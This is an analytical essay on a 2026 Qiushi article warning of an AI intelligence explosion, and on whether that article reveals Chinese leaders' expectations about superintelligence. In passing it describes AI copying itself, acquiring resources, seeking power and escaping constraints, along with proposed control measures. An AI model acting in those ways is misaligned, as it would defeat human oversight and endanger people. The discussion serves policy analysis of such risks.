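The next remedy is a flexible system of rules. Qing Yuan argues that AI changes so quickly, and its future is so uncertain, that governments have no existing experience to copy, and that no country should push a single regulatory model on others. Qing Yuan wants governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to set safety red lines that nobody may cross, but doesn't specify those lines. One might, for example, forbid a model to copy itself onto another company's computers, and another might forbid developers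 to let AI design its successor without supervision. The second would bear directly on an intelligence explosion, but would also restrict some experimentation.

Qing Yuan treats uncertainty as a reason for flexibility. This makes sense for most of the dangers in the essay, because governments can correct a bad rule on deepfakes after a year. The argument is weaker when one possible outcome is a threat to human survival. In that case, if nobody can predict what an agent will be able to do, a regulator might reasonably demand proof of safety before release.

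Two remedies deal with relations between countries. Rich countries should help poor ones with computing power, training and cheaper AI systems, and governments should keep talking about autonomous weapons, algorithms and data. Because rival blocs can't reach full agreement soon, they should begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects: climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and public services. Successful small projects would build trust for harder subjects later.

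This order has some merit. Qing Yuan blames falling trust between the great powers for the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessment, and officials who have run a flood-warning system together may find it easier to call one another in an emergency. But running such a system would not teach them how to test a model for hidden goals. "Easy first, hard later" (先易后难) also leaves the most dangerous subject until last, even though Qing Yuan complains that negotiations take years while AI changes by the day. An intelligence explosion could therefore come while countries were still cooperating only on easier subjects such as weather forecasting.

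Hu Naying was less alarmed and gave much more practical advice. Hu recommended cutting a model's network connection rather than relying on an instruction not to go online, and giving models only the permissions a task needs. A person should confirm any operation that involves money, important data or production equipment. Highly autonomous models should undergo independent tests before release, after major updates and when they gain new tools. These measures might not stop an intelligence explosion, but they address the "signs" that Qing Yuan mentions but does not explain.

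The difference is partly one of genre. Hu Naying is a specialist who writes about engineering and management, while Qing Yuan's piece is a theory essay on diplomacy. A call to slow down would also have contradicted the government, which in September had rejected American proposals for a slowdown. Zhong Yan had written in July that the answer to the risk was by no means to refuse to develop and use AI.

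### The byline and the other essays

Qing Yuan's essay looks less like part of a campaign when compared with Qiushi's earlier AI essays from 2026. Yang Rudai's article, published two weeks before it, was about productivity, and Wen Ping's commentary in the July issue was about keeping technology a tool. The newsletter Sinocism, which published an English version of Wen Ping's commentary, identifies "Wen Ping" as a pen name. Qing Yuan's identity is still unclear.

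Unlike Wen Ping, Qing Yuan never calls AI humanity's tool, and describes the object of governance as a "variable" (变量) whose abilities keep leaping forward. The two essays appeared four months apart, with several well-known incidents in between, but two essays under different bylines are too few to show that the journal's position had changed.

The editors ran the essay under the column heading "Focus on AI" rather than as a commentator article, which would have presented it as the journal's own view. They had run a commentator article in 2024 on Xi's concept of new quality productive forces.

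### The reprints of 27 November

On 27 November, Qiushi's website reissued almost all of the essay in three extracts. The first, which contains the warning, went up at 17:43:39, the second 13 seconds later, and the third 12 seconds after that. Xi's opening quotation is missing from the first extract but appears at the top of the second. The third has the same title as Xi's Shanghai speech.

The editors cut a long essay into three short pieces for the web, and one of them contained the warning. The reprint is therefore weaker evidence that they wanted to promote the warning in particular.

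Each extract credits Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming as planners. They also edited Zhong Yan's commentary in July. They may have a particular interest in loss of control, or they may handle whatever the website publishes on AI. Their names are not on the original essay, so there is no evidence that they wrote it.

### Three days before Xi met Trump

The essay went online at 9 a.m. on Monday 16 November. On 19 November, Xi met President Trump at the Shenzhen summit of APEC, the forum for Pacific Rim economies. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said the next day that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting was short and added little.

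The essay can be read as preparation for the meeting. Qing Yuan calls for more "strategic communication", criticises export controls and says that no country can manage these risks alone, all of which suited a host about to discuss AI with an American president. A warning about human survival would also have given Xi's officials a way to explain to the Chinese public why they were talking to a rival.

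The timing was more likely a coincidence. Number 22 of Qiushi is always the second issue of November. Qing Yuan doesn't mention Trump, the meeting or the AI dialogue that the two governments had announced in September. The essay lists the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the South-East Asian association ASEAN as bodies that have issued statements on AI, but omits APEC, whose leaders were about to meet in China. An author writing for that week would almost certainly have included it. The editors knew the date of the summit and could have held the essay back, so they presumably saw no harm in the timing.

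### How readers took it

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Three other texts support his assessment, since none of them stated a threat to human survival so directly and in the author's own voice. Zeng Yi spoke of "irreversible danger" in People's Daily, but as an expert answering questions. The study guide to the Third Plenum has far more authority than Qing Yuan, but its line about "the fate of all mankind" could refer to prosperity. Xi warned in January that AI must not "spiral out of control", but did not say what would happen if it did.

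However, Sheehan's judgement is about the outlet, which has more authority than the essay. jacquesthibs notes that some may read the passage as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Even that reading may overstate the passage's authority, because the editors publish the journal's views in its name, and this essay ran under a personal byline. By printing the claim and leaving it unchanged in the extracts, the editors showed that they found it acceptable, but not necessarily that they agreed with it.

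Some Chinese readers thought Qing Yuan meant only a burst of progress. If so, the sentence does not give an intelligence explosion as the mechanism, but Qing Yuan is still warning that frontier models show signs of escaping constraints and that human survival might come under threat. The dispute over translation therefore affects whether we can say Qing Yuan accepts I. J. Good's theory more than it affects how bad the author thinks things could get.

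Chinese companies were meanwhile treating self-improvement as a practical matter. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large models, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take general AI seriously, but not superintelligence. Qing Yuan mentions no Chinese company and does not ask any of them to stop working on models that train themselves.

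## Whether the commentary shows what the leaders expect

Chinese executives can say openly that they want a model that trains itself, but foreign readers have no way to ask Politburo members what they expect of AI. Some readers therefore try to infer it from essays such as Qing Yuan's. Their argument has four premises:

- People who know the leaders' thinking approve such essays before publication.
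- They approve an essay because the leaders agree with it, and would not print it if the leaders only tolerated it.
- The author is predicting superintelligence, and is not just raising it as a possibility.
- The leaders have a view on superintelligence and are choosing to keep quiet about it.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If a reader gives each premise a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones above it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The leaders might expect superintelligence even if a premise is false, but the essay would not be a good reason to think they do.

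### What the editors could know

An editor at Qiushi, the Central Committee's journal, has to know what the leaders have said and which subjects are off limits. An editor can know both without knowing whether Politburo members expect superintelligence by 2030, particularly if the members have never discussed it.

The best reply is that people have discussed the subject with Xi, or tried to. The Economist reported that Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, brought him a warning about catastrophic AI risks in July 2023. In June 2024 Xi wrote to Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award in computer science, to praise his work on AI. The next month Yao said AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons.

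But these contacts show only what Xi may have heard, not what he concluded or told any editor. He also had advisers on the other side. The Economist describes Zhu Songchun, the critic of large language models, as a Party adviser who compared AI development to Mao's programme to build nuclear weapons and a satellite.

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, often talks to officials from the state planning agency and the Foreign Ministry. In 2025 he wrote in *China's AI Strategy* that the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, may never arrive. He suggested that AI's abilities might keep getting closer to that point without reaching it, and that the dream of superintelligence is mainly a comfort to American companies as Chinese rivals overtake them. If access to officials made an author a reliable guide to the leaders' beliefs,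 Di's essay would be evidence that they do not expect superintelligence.

### Agreement or tolerance

In August 2026, Qunzhong (群众, "The Masses"), the Party journal of Jiangsu province, published a set of essays, *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the questions of the times on AI"). The editors used questions from Xi's July speech as the essays' titles. Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, answered the question about how people will get along with machines that think.

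Tang wrote that AI already surpasses the strongest human brain in logical rigour and breadth of data, and he asked whether people could remain rulers of the world. In his view, AI still lacks intuition, morality, emotion and taste, but he would not say it always will. He argued that the relationship between people and AI will be complicated and dangerous until people treat one another humanely.

A month earlier, Zhu Konglin had answered the same question in People's Daily Overseas Edition, describing AI as an assistant and advising readers not to panic. The two answers differ too much for both to represent the leadership's view. Xi raised the question, and editors let scholars give their own answers.

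Qiushi is stricter than a provincial journal, and its editors would be especially careful with a sentence about human survival. Its publication there makes it unlikely that the leaders strongly object to the sentence, but doesn't show that they agree with it, since leaders with no opinion on superintelligence would not object either.

### A prediction or a possibility

Qing Yuan hedged the claims about AI's goals and the threat to survival, and regulators had described much the same danger without predicting it. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes an AI safety framework released in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to the framework, it cannot be ruled out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Officials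 use this wording for a danger they want to prepare for, whatever they think of its probability.

Qing Yuan's "may" is probably deliberate, because the same paragraph states other dangers plainly. This weakens the objection that Chinese official writers hedge out of habit and that the word therefore tells us little. A stronger objection is that Qing Yuan put no "may" in front of the intelligence explosion itself, though the Chinese phrase for the explosion is ambiguous.

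### Restraint or no view

The leaders' silence is harder to explain as restraint because senior officials do make frightening statements about AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports on the September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who wrote that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Chen also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but he did not raise an alarm about human extinction.

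Chen may have left out extinction because his essay appeared a day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and a Chinese minister writing about it would have helped Amodei's case. The leaders might also worry about frightening investors or the public.

However, this reply undermines the rest of the argument. If the leaders wanted nobody to talk about extinction, editors who knew their thinking would have cut Qing Yuan's sentence two months later. The inference therefore holds only if the leaders wanted the idea in print but not under their own names. The Party does sometimes publish ideas this way, which is one purpose of its pen names, but nothing about the byline Qing Yuan shows that it did so here.

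### Other explanations for the warning

The simplest alternative is that Qing Yuan borrowed the idea from AI safety research, some of it Chinese. Sheehan writes that in October 2023 Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which warned that unchecked AI could lead to humanity's "marginalization or extinction".

The idea then appeared in official documents. AsiaOne reports that an expanded version of the regulators' framework, from September 2025, describes AI making a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. In a commentary on the regulator's website, an expert later explained that one of the framework's principles was meant to guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development. Qing Yuan's sentence also goes from a rapid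 rise in intelligence to unwanted goals to a threat to survival, so the main novelty in November 2026 was the journal that printed the claim. Someone could have written the sentence after reading the regulator's website, without knowing anything about the Politburo's private views.

The warning could also have been diplomacy, but then its wording would probably have been different. The two governments had agreed on 26 September to hold a dialogue on AI, and ChinaTechNews reported that the next session was due in November, the month when Xi met Trump. When Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence", China's Foreign Ministry said that it "attaches importance" to his decision, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Qing Yuan never uses Trump's term, although an author writing to please his officials would have had good reason to use it.

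Qiushi's website reissued the passage with the warning eight days after Xi and Trump met, too late to help prepare for the meeting. This is evidence against the summit as the reason for the reissue, but not against diplomacy in general, since the editors could have had the dialogue in mind.

China's bid to lead global governance explains more of the essay. A danger that no country can handle alone is a good argument for international bodies, and Qing Yuan praises the one that China has just launched in Shanghai. Sheehan similarly argues that signing the declaration at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit kept China's place in international talks, whether or not Chinese leaders shared the fears in the declaration.

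China may be using the danger of losing control of AI to gain influence abroad, but its regulators also appear to believe in at least the milder forms of that danger. Officials warn about loss of control at home too, which they would have little reason to do if foreign influence were their only aim. Xi gave his January 2026 warning to Party officials. In May, Chinese regulators issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour.

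The last explanation is that the Party has no fixed line on superintelligence, so editors print a range of opinions. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes advisers who present AI as a solution to China's economic problems and sceptics who see wasted resources. This explanation fits the commentary as a whole better than the others, because it accounts for Di, Tang and Qing Yuan together. It doesn't explain why Qing Yuan chose this particular danger, whereas the borrowing explanation does.

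| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders expect superintelligence | Leaders' texts and long-term plans take up the claim, and articles that contradict it stop appearing | None yet, though the essay is only three weeks old |
| Borrowing from safety research | The warning closely follows earlier technical texts | It resembles the 2025 framework |
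| Diplomacy before the summit | The warning disappears after the meeting | Qiushi's website reissued it |
| A bid to lead global governance | Warnings for foreigners, few at home | Warnings in both places |
| No fixed line | Official outlets contradict one another without correction | They did throughout 2026 |

Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how officials see China's technological and economic position. If so, official outlets could publish more warnings about AI as Chinese models catch up with American ones, even if no leader had changed their mind about superintelligence.

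### How much one essay should change a reader's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows why these explanations matter. Suppose that before reading Qing Yuan's essay, someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the leaders expect superintelligence. They also think there is a 60 per cent chance that Qiushi would print such an essay if the leaders do expect it, and a 30 per cent chance if they don't.

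Imagine 100 versions of China that fit what this reader knows. In 20 of them the leaders expect superintelligence, and Qiushi prints the essay in 12 of those. In the other 80, Qiushi prints it in 24. The essay therefore appears in 36 versions, and the leaders expect superintelligence in 12 of them:

12 ÷ (12 + 24) = 33 per cent

The essay raises the probability that the leaders expect superintelligence from 20 to 33 per cent, but it is still more likely that they do not. To raise the probability to 50 per cent, the essay would have to be four times as likely to appear if the leaders expect superintelligence as it would be if they do not.

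If Qiushi is equally likely to print the essay whatever the leaders expect, the essay is not evidence of what they expect. If the chance is 30 per cent in both cases, the essay appears in 6 of the 20 versions and 24 of the other 80. Those 6 are 20 per cent of the 30 versions in which it appears, the same share as 20 of the original 100.

Borrowing and loose editorial control make the essay more likely to appear even if the leaders do not expect general AI. If these two factors raise the chance of its appearing in that case from 30 to 50 per cent, the estimated probability that the leaders do expect general AI falls to 23 per cent.

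Another problem is that readers noticed this essay because it was the most striking of many. Suppose Party outlets print 100 essays on AI in a year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of containing such a warning if the leaders do not have the expectation, and a 4 per cent chance if they do. The chance of at least one warning is then 87 per cent without the expectation and 98 per cent with it, so finding one is only weak evidence that the leaders have the expectation.

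| Assumption | Chance of seeing a warning if the leaders expect superintelligence | Chance if they do not | Resulting probability that they expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Equally likely | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Rival explanations are strong | 60% | 50% | 23% |
| Most striking of 100 essays | 98% | 87% | 22% |

Someone who mistook the web extract of 27 November for a second, independent essay would wrongly go from 33 to 50 per cent.

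The leaders' own silence is evidence too. Suppose the probability that they would stay silent about superintelligence is 50 per cent if they expect it and 80 per cent if they don't. Their silence then lowers the 33 per cent to 24, close to where the reader started. Anyone who thinks the silence is pure restraint would use the same probability in both cases and stay at 33 per cent, so the result depends a good deal on the premise about restraint.

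### Who used the phrases first?

If commentators knew what the leaders were thinking, their articles might contain new phrases before the leaders used them in public. The phrases "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) and "loss of control" (失控) are suitable for testing this because Xi used both in his July 2026 speech.

The phrase "always under human control" appeared in China's ethical norms for AI two years before Xi used it in his Global AI Governance Initiative. A governance committee under the science ministry published the norms on 25 September 2021. The ministry's announcement listed six basic requirements, including keeping AI controllable and trustworthy, and said the drafters had considered public concerns about privacy, prejudice, discrimination and fairness. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation, notes that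 the document has no penalties and does not explain how anyone would enforce it.

The phrase began as a general principle in a document mainly about everyday harms. Someone could support it without believing in superintelligence, because people want control over ordinary machines too. Xi had adopted the phrase three years before Qing Yuan repeated it in November 2026.

"Loss of control" is harder to date, because 失控 is an everyday word. According to AsiaOne, the September 2024 framework was the first in China to include an explicit scenario of AI escaping control in the future. A year later the regulators included "preventing loss of control" in a principle. Weng Chunlu's article appeared between the two, and Zeng Yi's interview appeared in the same month as Xi's first known warning.

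| Phrase | Early use by experts or regulators | First known use by Xi | Qing Yuan, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always under human control | September 2021 | October 2023 | Repeats it |
| Loss of control | September 2024 | January 2026 in English reports; July 2026 in Chinese | Does not use it |
| Intelligence explosion | 2021, in the computer scientist Wen Gao's paper | None | Uses it |

Experts and regulators used both phrases before Xi did, one by 25 months and the other by at least 16. This is more likely because officials adopted wording from experts, as Sheehan found with other AI policies, than because the experts and regulators knew what Xi was thinking. If so, expert writing helps to predict what the leaders will say because it influences them, and a technical framework may be a better guide to their future language than an essay in a theory journal.

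The test is also biased towards finding that commentary predicts the leaders' language, because it starts with phrases that Xi adopted. It misses terms like "intelligence explosion", which Gao and his co-authors used five years before Qing Yuan did, but which no leader is known to have used in public.

### What outside analysts have concluded

In August 2024 The Economist asked whether Xi was an "AI doomer". It relied on the Third Plenum's decision, the study guide that Xi is said to have edited, and his letter to Yao. The letter is the weakest evidence, because Yao is perhaps China's most respected computer scientist and Xi could praise his work without sharing his fears about AI. The Economist left the question open and described an elite divided between people who feared AI and people who wanted to speed up its development.

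Nineteen months later The New York Times asked nearly the opposite question in *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* It found Chinese people much more optimistic about AI than people in the West. One example is the director Jia Zhangke, who made a short film with the video generator Seedance and said he was not worried that technology would replace movies. The article is good evidence of how the public feels about new products, but we can learn very little from it about what the Politburo expects of superintelligence.

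Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, offers a historical reason for official optimism. Deng Xiaoping made science and technology the core of his modernisation programme after 1978, and the economy had grown roughly a hundredfold by the early 2020s. Officials whose careers covered those decades could easily see AI as the next source of growth without thinking about superintelligence. Similarly, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in her introduction to the English translation of Di's essay that the leadership seemed so far to prefer applying AI in specific areas over pursuing superintelligence. But she thought Xi's faith in AI to fix all the country's problems was as "messianic" as the American pursuit.

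*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026) has the widest range of opinions. Derek Thompson, an American journalist, questioned a dozen experts over two weeks that September. Sheehan told him that Xi sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries. Sheehan said Americans fit every new incident or mathematical breakthrough into a story about whether AGI is close, while China's political leaders have not been drawn to the conclusion that it is. He added that this didn't make the people who worry about safety wrong.

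Sheehan's verdict on Qing Yuan's essay two months later doesn't contradict this, because he was assessing what a journal had printed, and his remarks to Thompson were about what the leaders believe.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say that AGI is their goal, and other companies have told investors that they want to achieve recursive self-improvement. Thompson mentions a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke of his devotion to building AGI. But this evidence is about companies, which need to impress investors and recruit engineers. The government can support the industry for its present products without sharing its founders'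 ambitions.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab raises a different difficulty, which is that each country's ideas about human-level AI may reflect what it already has. She finds that Chinese researchers, whose country is short of advanced chips but strong in robotics, tend to imagine it emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine software suddenly improving itself.

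If Chinese leaders share this picture, they might expect human-level AI without ever mentioning superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. Foreign analysts who search for those words would then miss the expectation. The expectation might appear in plans for robots instead, but a government that expected only better factories would also write such plans.

### Fearing a risk and expecting it soon

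Several of these analysts are answering different questions. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese authorities regard AI's escape from human oversight as "serious enough to plan for". That can be true even if they think such an escape is unlikely or many decades away.

Wen Gao's paper warned of catastrophe, but at a conference in Shanghai three years later, he described general AI as a distant possibility. He had reason to want safety research, but not to expect an emergency soon. In the China Daily excerpts, Zeng Yi says the concern comes from uncertainty, and asks what would happen if superintelligence turned out to be "super-malevolent" instead of "super-altruistic".

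Chorzempa said that Chinese laboratories leave work on alignment and security to their American rivals and expect to benefit from it. A company that thinks this way might expect general AI within a few years and not be very afraid of it.

Xi's calls for measures against loss of control are evidence of concern, but they give no date for when it might happen. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy advisers like to quote an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A leader who feared AI but thought superintelligence was far off could sensibly build data centres and write safety rules at the same time.

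That is roughly what China is doing, but it doesn't prove that its leaders think superintelligence is far off. Leaders who expected it within three years, and did not trust the United States to stop, might also keep building while they wrote rules. If Washington offered a slowdown that China could verify and that did not lock in America's lead, leaders who expected superintelligence soon and feared it would have a strong reason to accept, while leaders who thought it distant would have less reason. The proposal that Beijing rejected in September was a poor test, because Amodei wanted to protect the lead of the United States and its allies.
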